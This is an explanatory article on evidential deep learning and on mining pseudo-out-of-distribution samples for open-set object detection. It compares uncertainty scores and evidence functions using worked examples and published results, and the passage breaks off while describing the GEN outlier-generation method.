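# Mining pseudo out-of-distribution training samples for evidential deep learning

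## What is an evidential classifier, and why would it train on stand-ins for unknown data?

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for training neural networks to output both a predicted class and a measure of how much evidence supports any class at all. While an ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class, an evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such lists of class probabilities. A flat distribution means that the network found little evidence for any class. The practical aim is to reject inputs that fit no known class. For example, a detector trained to recognize cars, birds and horses will eventually be given an image of a zebra, and its output should show that none of those classes fits. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from outside the distribution that produced the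 training data.

Training sets rarely contain labeled OOD inputs. Some methods therefore take the available samples that a model is most uncertain about and train on them as substitutes, called pseudo-OOD samples. Mining means selecting these samples by a score rather than collecting or generating them. Most of this work is in open-set object detection, which involves finding every known object in an image and marking objects from classes the model wasn't trained to recognize as unknown.

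### How a softmax classifier becomes overconfident

Most classifiers end in a softmax function. The network computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$, and softmax turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this forced choice among known classes as the standard setting of classification.

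Softmax discards the overall magnitude of the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a photograph of a horse produces logits of 1 for car, 0 for bird and 6 for horse, while a photograph of a zebra produces −4, −5 and 1. The raw response to the zebra is much weaker, with every logit five lower, but softmax gives "horse" a probability of 0.991 in both cases. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) cites this loss of magnitude to explain why the largest raw logit rejects unknown inputs better than the largest softmax probability does. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) shows a real case in which a standard detector, trained on a dataset without zebras, labels a zebra as a horse with high confidence.

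The network architecture is part of the problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, on each. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually enters one region and stays there. Each logit then changes linearly, so the gap between the logit with the greatest slope and the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1. This holds for almost every input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

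The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded, so measurements matter more there. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its confidence (the largest class probability) averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and still averaged 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 0.991 on digits and 0.821 on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters.

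There is a gap in both cases that a threshold can exploit. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* also found that classifiers with better accuracy on the known classes tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones, so softmax confidence is useful. But it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) gives the example of two overlapping classes and an output of 50% each. The input may lie in the overlap, which is aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the data itself), or the network may have no basis for a judgement, which is epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). Either could produce the same probabilities. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites earlier judgements on this point, including one from 2020 that softmax reliably captures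 only aleatoric uncertainty.

### Evidence in place of probabilities

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, removed the softmax and put in its place an activation that cannot go negative, such as ReLU. They read the $K$ outputs as evidence: $e_k \ge 0$ is the amount of support that the input gives to class $k$. Everything else follows by arithmetic:

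$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_k$ define a density over all possible probability vectors $p$, proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$, which is constant when every $\alpha_k$ equals 1 and grows more peaked as the parameters rise. $S$ is the strength of the distribution, and $\hat p_k$ is the expected probability of class $k$, which replaces the softmax output. The vacuity $u$ equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates for any class. The scheme comes from subjective logic, a calculus of opinions in which each class has a belief $b_k = e_k/S$, and these beliefs sum to one with the vacuity, which represents "I do not know".

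The 2018 paper works through a ten-class case. With no evidence, all ten parameters are 1, the strength is 10, the vacuity is 1 and each class has an expected probability of 0.1. With 40 units of evidence for one class, that class's parameter is 41 and the other nine remain 1, so the strength is 50, the vacuity is 0.2 and the favoured class has an expected probability of 0.82. With 40 units for each of the ten classes, every expected probability is again 0.1, but the strength is 410 and the vacuity is about 0.02. An evidential output can therefore distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, which is impossible from the class probabilities alone.

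If ReLU turns the logits of the earlier example into evidence, the horse has evidence of 1, 0 and 6, a strength of 10 and a vacuity of 0.3. The zebra has evidence of 0, 0 and 1, a strength of 4 and a vacuity of 0.75. The vacuities differ because the evidence keeps the magnitude that softmax discarded. The example assumed that the zebra's logits would be low, but whether they are depends on training.

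### The 2018 loss

To train the network, Sensoy and colleagues averaged the ordinary squared error over the Dirichlet distribution. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For one training sample the average is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1} \right]$$

The first term is the error of the expected probabilities, and the fraction is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows. In the ten-class case, a sample with no evidence has a loss of about 0.98, and one with 40 units for the correct class has a loss of about 0.04, so gradient descent tends to raise evidence for the correct class. Averaging the cross-entropy loss in the same way gives $\sum_k y_k(\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_k))$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Sensoy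 and colleagues found that this version produced excessive belief and trained less stably, though some later detection losses use forms of it.

Squared error alone tolerates stray evidence. A network may learn that a large loop in a handwritten digit supports "zero", and then meet a six with the same loop. If such sixes are rare, weakening the loop pattern costs more on the zeros than it saves on the sixes, and some evidence for "zero" stays on the sixes. The full loss therefore has a second term:

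$$\lambda_t \, \mathrm{KL}\big[ D(p \mid \tilde\alpha) \,\|\, D(p \mid \langle 1, \dots, 1\rangle) \big], \qquad \tilde\alpha_k = y_k + (1 - y_k)\,\alpha_k$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The vector $\tilde\alpha$ has the correct class's entry reset to 1 and the other entries unchanged, so the penalty is zero only when every wrong class has zero evidence. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because applying the full penalty from the start could push the output toward a uniform distribution for samples that the network would later have learned to classify.

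In early tests, Sensoy and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, or trained them on five CIFAR-10 classes and then showed them the other five. In both tests, the evidential network spread its expected probabilities more evenly across the known classes when shown unfamiliar inputs than the softmax, dropout, ensemble and Bayesian networks did. It lost little or no accuracy on the known classes, scoring 99.3% on digits against 99.4% for plain softmax, and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes against 76%. To compare the methods fairly, however, Sensoy and colleagues scored them all by the entropy of their class probabilities, so these tests did not directly check vacuity.

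### What the loss leaves open

Both terms of the loss are sums over the training samples, all of which are labelled with known classes. The loss therefore doesn't depend on what the network outputs for an unknown class, such as a zebra. The KL term removes evidence for wrong classes, such as "car" for a picture of a horse, but only on training samples. When an evidential classifier does show low evidence on unfamiliar inputs, that is a by-product of how it generalises.

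Ulmer and colleagues write that Dirichlet networks trained in the usual way "are not incentivized to behave" as their designers intend. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding that the 2018 method lowers its confidence on hard samples near a class boundary but stays confident on OOD samples. This is in tension with the 2018 results, but either outcome is possible when the loss places no constraint on OOD inputs. Hein and colleagues' ray argument also applies to evidential networks. If the network uses ReLU units throughout and the logit of some class keeps rising as the input scales up, evidence grows without limit and vacuity tends to 0, even though the input is far from any training sample.

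The obvious repair is to put some unfamiliar inputs into the loss. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) writes the common form as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{O}}\big[s(f(x))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is a set of proxy OOD samples and $s$ is a confidence score for the classifier $f$. Minimising this term pushes confidence down on the proxies; evidential methods adapt it in several ways, for instance by penalising evidence.

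The results depend heavily on what $\mathcal{O}$ contains. When Hein and colleagues filled it with smoothed noise images, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.327. On CIFAR-100, which consists of photographs of other classes, it fell only from 0.764 to 0.761, so noise barely helped with the harder and more relevant case of an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph.

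Mining tries to fill $\mathcal{O}$ with samples closer to that case. The model scores each candidate sample for uncertainty, and a rule selects those with the highest scores, often a fixed number of them. An added loss then trains the model to treat the selected samples as unknown. This is circular because the scores come from the same model whose uncertainty was in doubt. If the model confidently classifies an unknown object as a horse, the object will score low and won't be selected.

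### Where a detector finds its candidates

The candidates in most of this work are pieces of images. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, which Han and colleagues use as their baseline, starts with a region proposal network. This network draws many boxes, called region proposals, on the image and gives each an objectness score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. The second stage classifies the contents of each box and adjusts its edges.

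Training needs a label for every proposal, but human annotators have drawn only a few boxes. The usual way to label proposals is by their intersection over union (IoU) with the drawn boxes, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled box and a proposal are both 100 by 100 pixels and the proposal lies 20 pixels to the side, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.67. At 50 pixels to the side, the IoU is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the first proposal counts as foreground and takes the object's label, while the second counts as background.

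Han and colleagues point out that unknown objects appear in a detector's training images, but without labels. Under this rule, the detector learns to classify a proposal that fits a zebra perfectly as background, because the proposal overlaps no labelled box, and the background class is easy to confuse with the unknown one. Mining is plausible in detection because some background proposals contain objects of untaught classes, though others contain only things like grass. *UADet* (2024) uses overlap with labelled boxes and the objectness score to distinguish the two kinds of proposal, and reports that each signal improves the detection of unknown objects.

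*Boosting Few-Shot Open-Set Object Detection via Prompt Learning and Robust Decision Boundary* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the whole procedure with a few-shot detector, which has only a handful of labelled examples for some known classes. Its classifier has $K+2$ outputs, one for each of the $K$ known classes, one for the background, and one for everything unknown. The method computes an uncertainty score from gradients for each proposal, or candidate box. It then takes the top-scoring proposals from foreground and background in a set ratio and trains the unknown output on them. It includes foreground proposals because a box may contain both a known car and a tyre that belongs to no known class. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their samples mix known and unknown features in this way and do not match the distribution of real unknowns.

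The methods differ most in the score they use to mine samples. By their account, Han and colleagues used maximum entropy, a 2024 detector now known as FOODv1 used an energy score, and its companion FOODv2 used evidential uncertainty. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes another variant, OW-DETR, which picks pseudo-unknowns by attention strength in the feature map and trains on them as foreground objects. *OOVDet* (2026) combines gradients with a Dirichlet output.

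### How researchers measure success

The usual measure for whole inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC conveniently requires no threshold, but a network with a fairly high AUROC can still perform poorly at a particular threshold. For example, the plain CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.850 against house numbers, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images also accepts 78% of the house numbers.

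Detection needs other measures, because a detector can also miss an object or misplace its box. Mean average precision (mAP) covers the known classes. The average precision for a class is the area under the curve of precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found), traced by going through the detections in order of confidence. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled object of that class is high enough. mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects in the test images that the detector reports as unknown. A detector that called everything unknown could score very well on unknown recall, so this measure means little without mAP.

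Two further measures count the damage that unknown objects do to known classes. Absolute open-set error (AOSE) is the number of unknown objects that the detector reports as a known class. Wilderness impact (WI) compares precision on the known classes before and after unknown objects enter the test set:

$$\mathrm{WI} = 100 \times \left( \frac{P_{\text{known only}}}{P_{\text{known and unknown}}} - 1 \right)$$

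with both precisions taken at the same recall. A fall in precision from 0.90 to 0.75 gives a WI of 20, and lower is better. The results of Han and colleagues on a test set with 20 untaught classes show how these numbers can diverge. OpenDet is their own detector.

| Detector | mAP, known classes | WI | AOSE | Average precision, unknown class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 58.45 | 18.39 | 15,118 | 0 |
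| Faster R-CNN, score threshold raised to 0.1 | 57.91 | 18.83 | 11,941 | 0 |
| OpenDet | 58.75 | 14.95 | 11,286 | 14.93 |

OpenDet makes 3,832 fewer open-set errors than the plain baseline. But raising the baseline's score threshold, without retraining, removes 3,177 of the baseline's errors and lowers mAP by about half a point. The higher threshold does not improve WI, and average precision on the unknown class stays at zero. A low AOSE alone may mean only that a detector reports fewer objects.

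## How is uncertainty about one input computed from the Dirichlet output?

To rank region proposals by uncertainty, a mining rule has to reduce each proposal's Dirichlet parameters to a single number. There are several ways to do this, and which proposals rank as most uncertain depends on the method used.

Three invented outputs of a three-class classifier show where the uncertainty measures differ. The "clear" input has evidence (20, 1, 0), which strongly favours the first class. The "conflicting" input has evidence (10, 10, 10), and the "empty" input has (0, 0, 0). Adding one to each entry and summing gives Dirichlet strengths of 24, 33 and 3.

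### Vacuity and dissonance

Vacuity, $K/S$, is 0.125 for the clear input, 0.09 for the conflicting input and 1 for the empty one. It depends only on the total evidence, not on how that evidence is divided among the classes. The clear input has 21 units of evidence and the conflicting input has 30, so the clear input has higher vacuity even though it is much easier to classify.

Dissonance measures the conflict that vacuity ignores. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, take it from subjective logic and compute it from the beliefs $b_k = e_k/S$:

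$$\mathrm{diss} = \sum_{k} b_k \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j \, \mathrm{Bal}(b_j, b_k)}{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j}, \qquad \mathrm{Bal}(b_j, b_k) = 1 - \frac{|b_j - b_k|}{b_j + b_k}$$

The balance term is 1 when two classes have equal belief and 0 when either has none. The fraction is the average balance between class $k$ and the other classes, giving more weight to classes with more belief. For the clear input, the first two beliefs are 20/24 and 1/24, so their balance is 2/21, or about 0.095. The third class has no belief and adds nothing. The dissonance is therefore (20/24 + 1/24) × 0.095, or about 0.08. For the conflicting input, every balance is 1, so dissonance is the sum of the beliefs, 30/33, or about 0.91. The empty input has no belief in any class, so its dissonance is 0 by convention.

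Mining by vacuity would therefore select the input with the least evidence first, while mining by dissonance would select the one with conflicting evidence. Hu and colleagues want high vacuity for OOD samples and high dissonance for known samples near a class boundary. By that distinction, mining by dissonance would mostly collect hard examples of known classes.

### Scores based on entropy

The most familiar score is the entropy of the expected probabilities:

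$$H[\hat p] = -\sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.456 for the clear input. It is 1.099, the maximum for three classes, for both the conflicting and empty inputs, so it cannot distinguish them. *Beyond First-Order Uncertainty Estimation with Evidential Models for Open-World Recognition* (Corbière, Lafon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a photograph and a drawing of a husky, a dog that looks much like a wolf. Both images have a top class probability of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.97, although only the photograph resembles the training data.

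The Dirichlet distribution allows a finer analysis. Suppose one draws a probability vector $p$ from it, computes the entropy of that vector, and averages over many draws. Ulmer and colleagues give this expected entropy in closed form, with the digamma function $\psi$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H[p]\big] = \sum_k \hat p_k \big(\psi(S+1) - \psi(\alpha_k + 1)\big)$$

Expected entropy, the average entropy of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet, is used as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It is 0.420 for the clear input, 1.069 for the conflicting input and 0.833 for the empty one. The empty input scores lower than the conflicting one because its Dirichlet is flat, so many draws give most of the probability to one class and have low entropy. The conflicting input's Dirichlet is concentrated around equal probabilities, so nearly every draw has high entropy. Mining by expected entropy would therefore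 select the conflicting input.

Subtracting the expected entropy from the entropy of the mean leaves the mutual information between the class label and the probability vector:

$$I = H[\hat p] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[p]\big]$$

This is how much learning the label would reveal about $p$. It is 0.037 for the clear input, 0.030 for the conflicting one and 0.265 for the empty one. Ulmer and colleagues use it to measure distributional uncertainty, the kind that OOD inputs cause. Here it ranks the inputs in the same order as vacuity, and both oddly place the clear input above the conflicting one.

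Differential entropy measures how widely the Dirichlet density itself spreads over the possible probability vectors:

$$h = \log B(\alpha) + (S-K)\,\psi(S) - \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\,\psi(\alpha_k), \qquad B(\alpha) = \frac{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(S)}$$

Differential entropy can be negative because it applies to a density. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet, so the empty input has the highest value, −0.69, followed by the conflicting input at −2.36 and the clear one at −3.81. The clear input's density lies near the edge of the space of probabilities, where it has less room to spread than a density of similar strength at the centre. Differential entropy therefore rises with conflict as well as with missing evidence.

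Corbière and colleagues built a score, KLoS, that responds to both on purpose. It is the divergence between the network's Dirichlet and a target Dirichlet for a confident prediction:

$$\mathrm{KLoS} = \mathrm{KL}\big[ D(p \mid \alpha) \,\|\, D(p \mid \gamma) \big]$$

The target $\gamma$ has a 1 for every class except the predicted one, whose entry is $1 + 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty in their training loss. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which makes that entry 101, and the three inputs then score 8.2, 106.1 and 141.5. Because the score is a distance from a target strength, evidence well above the target also raises it. That could matter when a network produces too much evidence on an unfamiliar input, which lowers vacuity and mutual information.

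### The energy score

The energy score needs no Dirichlet distribution. Its standard form uses only the logits:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Low logits for every class mean high energy, which counts as high uncertainty. Like vacuity, energy keeps the magnitude that softmax discards. If the network turns logits into evidence with the exponential function, so that $e_k = e^{z_k}$, the sum inside the logarithm is exactly the total evidence, and

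$$u = \frac{K}{K + e^{-E}}$$

Vacuity then rises whenever energy rises, and the two scores put any set of inputs in the same order, as long as both sum over the same classes and use the same logits. Evidential training may still lead to different logits than ordinary training does. Once the network is trained, though, replacing energy with vacuity changes nothing about which samples a ranking rule selects. Assuming exponential evidence, the full comparison is:

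| Score | Clear (20, 1, 0) | Conflicting (10, 10, 10) | Empty (0, 0, 0) | Mined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 0.125 | 0.09 | 1 | Empty |
| Dissonance | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0 | Conflicting |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.456 | 1.099 | 1.099 | Tie: conflicting and empty |
| Expected entropy | 0.420 | 1.069 | 0.833 | Conflicting |
| Mutual information | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.265 | Empty |
| Differential entropy | −3.81 | −2.36 | −0.69 | Empty |
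| KLoS | 8.2 | 106.1 | 141.5 | Empty |
| Energy | −3.04 | −3.40 | Infinite | Empty |

A rule that selects two of the three inputs would choose the clear one second under vacuity, mutual information and energy, but the conflicting one second under differential entropy and KLoS. The choice of score can therefore change which inputs are selected even when the top-ranked input is the same.

On real images the differences can be small. Corbière and colleagues trained one evidential network on CIFAR-10 without OOD data and computed several scores from its outputs. The AUROC values for separating CIFAR-10 from three other image sets were:

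| Score | LSUN | TinyImageNet | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean | 0.838 | 0.823 | 0.601 |
| Mutual information | 0.846 | 0.806 | 0.613 |
| Differential entropy | 0.856 | 0.827 | 0.620 |

Entropy of the mean cannot distinguish the input with conflicting evidence from the one with no evidence, yet it beats mutual information on TinyImageNet and is never more than two points behind the best score in the table. Scores that measure missing evidence work poorly if the evidence doesn't decrease on OOD inputs. The low values on STL-10 are less surprising, since nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. An auxiliary network trained to predict a version of KLoS did better, at 0.876, 0.866 and 0.677. Researchers separately dispute whether any of these scores measures a lack of knowledge.

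### How the evidence function changes the scale

All the evidential scores start from non-negative evidence, and the network has to get there from logits that can have either sign. Researchers mostly use ReLU, softplus or the exponential function. The horse and zebra photographs of the earlier example, with logits of (1, 0, 6) and (−4, −5, 1), show how much this choice matters:

| Evidence function | Formula | Evidence at a logit of 0 | Vacuity, horse | Vacuity, zebra |
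|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Softplus | $\log(1 + e^{z})$ | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Exponential | $e^{z}$ | 1 | 0.007 | 0.52 |

Although the zebra is the more uncertain input in every row, a fixed threshold of 0.6 would select it under ReLU and softplus but not under the exponential. When all logits are zero, vacuity is 1 under ReLU, 0.59 under softplus and 0.5 under the exponential.

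The function that converts logits to evidence can also change which of two inputs has the higher vacuity. With ReLU, an input with logits (6, 0, 0) gets 6 units of evidence and one with logits (3, 3, 3) gets 9, so the first has the higher vacuity. With the exponential, they get about 405 and 60, so the second has the higher vacuity. The ranking changes because ReLU adds up the positive logits as they are, while the exponential makes the largest logit dominate the total.

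These comparisons hold the logits fixed, but a network trained with a different function would learn different logits. Pandey and Yu (2023) studied how the function affects training in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*. By the chain rule, the gradient at a logit is the gradient at the evidence times the slope of the evidence function. ReLU's slope is zero at any negative logit. If all of a sample's logits are negative, the sample has no evidence for any class and no longer changes the network, whatever its label. The slopes of softplus and the exponential approach zero as evidence vanishes, so learning slows but does not stop. At a logit of 0, the slope is 0.5 for softplus and 1 for the exponential, but at −4 both are about 0.018.

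Pandey and Yu demonstrated the effect by training a ReLU-based evidential network on four handwritten digits. The network learned two of them, but its evidence for the other two fell to zero within a few steps, and training accuracy stayed at 50%. A softmax network learned all four. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) extended the analysis in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* and called the effect a learning freeze, in which the learning signal from a sample shrinks in proportion to its evidence as that evidence nears zero.

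Pandey and Yu measured test accuracies on CIFAR-100 of 61.3% with ReLU, 74.5% with softplus and 76.1% with the exponential, using a loss based on the logarithm of the expected probability. When they used vacuity to separate CIFAR-100 images from images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.743 with ReLU, 0.806 with softplus and 0.880 with the exponential. An ordinary softmax network scored by its largest probability reached 0.867, so only the exponential version beat it, and by a small margin. Gao and colleagues report that most of the recent work on evidential learning uses softplus or the exponential instead of the ReLU of the 2018 method.

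The exponential doesn't prevent low evidence on training data. In another test on CIFAR-100, Pandey and Yu applied the full penalty on wrong-class evidence and counted the training samples with an average evidence of at most 0.01 per class, which means a vacuity of at least 0.99. There were 50,000 such samples (the whole training set) with ReLU, 48,318 with the exponential and 29,483 with softplus, so the exponential did worse than softplus despite the theoretical argument in its favour. Adding a loss term that raises correct-class evidence in proportion to vacuity cut the number to 30.

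This is a problem for mining because such a network may assign a vacuity near 1 to a labelled known object that it failed to learn. A rule that selects the highest values would then use that object as a pseudo out-of-distribution sample. Under ReLU, many candidates may also have a vacuity of exactly 1, so the score cannot rank those candidates.

### A detector with almost no vacuity

The few-shot detector of Wu and colleagues has the opposite problem. It builds on RegionCLIP, a model that represents image regions and text descriptions in a common space. For each class, the detector computes the cosine similarity $s$ between the proposal and a learned text prompt, divides it by a temperature of 0.01, and takes the exponential:

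$$e_k = \exp(s_k / 0.01)$$

A similarity of 0.25 gives evidence of $e^{25}$, or about $7 \times 10^{10}$. A similarity of 0.20 gives about $5 \times 10^{8}$. One of the detector's benchmarks has 15 known classes, so $K$ is 17 with the background and unknown outputs included. A single similarity of 0.25 then puts vacuity below $2.4 \times 10^{-10}$, whatever the other outputs are. Vacuity is 0.5 only when the average evidence per class is 1, as it is when every similarity is zero.

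The value of vacuity is therefore useless here as a measure of the detector's uncertainty. A proposal whose best similarity is 0.20 has a vacuity perhaps a hundred times higher than one at 0.25, but both are practically zero. Selecting proposals above a fixed vacuity threshold, such as 0.5, would yield none, and weighting a loss by vacuity would leave it with almost no effect.

Proposals can still be ranked by vacuity, because the exponential preserves differences in similarity. The "plus one" in each Dirichlet parameter is negligible at this scale, so vacuity is almost exactly $K e^{E}$, where $E$ is the energy computed from the scaled similarities. The ranking depends mainly on each proposal's highest similarity. With 17 outputs, the other similarities can affect the result by at most as much as a 0.028 change in the highest one. Selecting a fixed number of proposals with the highest vacuity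 is therefore close to selecting those whose highest similarity is lowest.

Mutual information is also hard to compute accurately at this strength. It is usually around $10^{-10}$, and the standard formula obtains it by subtracting much larger numbers. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot resolve such a small difference, so the ranking of inputs by mutual information could be rounding noise.

Within their framework, Wu and colleagues tested a mining rule that selects the samples with the highest evidential uncertainty. This is possible because the rule only requires ranking the samples.

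### Why vacuity depends on the number of classes

With $K$ classes and total evidence $T$, vacuity equals $K/(K+T)$. Thirty units of evidence give a vacuity of 0.09 with three classes, 0.40 with twenty and 0.77 with a hundred. Vacuity rises with the number of classes because the "plus one" for each class acts like one imaginary observation, so the same real evidence makes up a smaller share of the total.

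Subjective logic allows other choices of prior. Hu and colleagues give the general form as $\alpha_k = e_k + a_k W$, where $a_k$ is the prior probability of class $k$ and $W$ is the total weight of the prior. Vacuity is then $W/S$. They set $a_k = 1/K$ and $W = K$, which they describe as default values, and this gives the usual formula $K/S$. If $W$ were fixed at 2, a total of 30 units of evidence would give a vacuity of 0.0625 regardless of the number of classes. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues call the $K/S$ formula "somewhat arbitrary" and say that it does not follow from subjective logic.

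McNamara's May 2026 paper shows how this dependence can distort an evaluation. She examined evidential language models that answer multiple-choice questions, treating each answer option as a class. In the basic experiment, she fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on four-option science questions from a dataset called OBQA. She then tested how well vacuity separated OBQA questions from those in ARC-Challenge, another science dataset. Finally, she added empty classes with zero evidence to the vacuity calculation, without changing the model or its answers.

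| Classes counted, OBQA | Classes counted, ARC-Challenge | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.581 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.581 | 0.346 |

If every input receives the same number $m$ of empty classes, its vacuity changes from $u$ to

$$u' = \frac{u\,(K+m)}{K + m u}$$

which always increases with $u$. The order of the inputs stays the same, and so do AUROC and AUPR. If only the OOD inputs receive a fifth class, their vacuity rises by up to a quarter. That is enough to lift most of them above the known inputs when the two groups have similar vacuities to begin with. The apparent success of the detector then comes from the counting.

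McNamara found this mismatch in released research code. The code for IB-EDL, an evidential method that limits how much information the model can use as evidence, counted five classes for the ARC datasets, although 99.5% of ARC questions have four options. She traced the setting to an earlier codebase and found it in a third project too. Rerunning the IB-EDL code with the correct number lowered AUROC on ARC-Easy from 0.961 to 0.596 for IB-EDL and from 0.855 to 0.546, which is close to chance, for the standard evidential method. In her separate implementation, the two scores fell from 0.972 to 0.545 and from 0.840 to 0.494, respectively. She saw the same pattern when she repeated that version with a different language model, Qwen3.5-9B.

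Vacuity computed from the correct counts did not fail in every test. On mathematics questions, which differ much more from OBQA, the standard method reached 0.918 with the released code and 0.898 with McNamara's own. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the IB-EDL values on the same questions differed between the two implementations (0.865 and 0.723).

The error can change which method appears better even when a study uses one setting throughout, although McNamara writes that it does not affect comparisons within such a study. In her results, with the released code and five classes for the mathematics questions, IB-EDL beats the standard method by 0.979 to 0.951. With four classes, it loses by 0.865 to 0.918. The five-class result comes from her own test, not a published comparison.

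She also notes that the problem doesn't directly apply to image classifiers, which have the same set of outputs for every input. Nor does it affect the ranking of proposals by vacuity within one detector, because they all have the same $K$. But a vacuity threshold transfers less well when $K$ changes. If a few-shot detector grows from 10 known classes to 15, the vacuity of a proposal with 30 units of evidence rises from 0.25 to 0.33, even though the detector found the same evidence in the image.

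Extra outputs for background and unknown objects also raise $K$, and their evidence counts towards $S$. A proposal with strong evidence for the unknown class therefore has low vacuity, even though the detector has correctly rejected every known class. Mining for proposals that lack known-class evidence would require leaving those two outputs out of the sum.

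## Why not use real or generated outliers instead?

Before they began mining pseudo-OOD samples, researchers took real inputs from a second dataset, and later trained generators to make artificial ones. Both methods give researchers more control over what the model learns to reject, but unlike mining, they require a second dataset or a trained generator.

### Borrowing another dataset

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) proposed a classifier that outputs Dirichlet parameters, like the evidential network of the same year. It was meant to produce a distribution concentrated on one class for a clear input, one concentrated on equal probabilities where classes overlap, and a flat one for an OOD input.

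Ordinary cross-entropy training does not determine the strength of the Dirichlet output. Parameters of (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) give the same expected probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so they have the same loss. Malinin and Gales therefore used a loss with two parts. The first pulls the output for each labelled sample towards a sharp Dirichlet at the correct class, and the second pulls the output for each OOD sample towards the flat Dirichlet. The second part is an average over OOD samples, so it requires a set of them. A follow-up, *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018), calls such training data necessary and suggests a second dataset as one source.

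Malinin and Gales reported in 2018 that Prior Networks, which are trained with a second dataset of OOD examples, beat earlier methods at detecting OOD and misclassified inputs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) points out that the true distribution of OOD inputs is unknown and no samples from it are available, so another real dataset has to stand in for it. A network trained this way might learn to recognise that dataset and remain confident on other unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls hand-picking such a set "often infeasible" for high-dimensional inputs because the space of possible outliers is so large.

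Some evidential methods train without OOD data. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) presents one such network, for continuous outputs. Its uncertainty was still higher on unfamiliar driving scenes, and it performed about as well as the baselines. But this kind of training doesn't guarantee higher uncertainty on OOD inputs, for the reason given earlier about the 2018 evidential loss.

### Generating outliers near the training data

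The 2020 method of Sensoy and colleagues, known as GEN, makes its own outliers by distorting training images. The difficulty is how much to distort them. A small change leaves an image that still belongs to its class, and a large one gives something so remote that the classifier learns little from rejecting it. GEN learns the amount in several steps:

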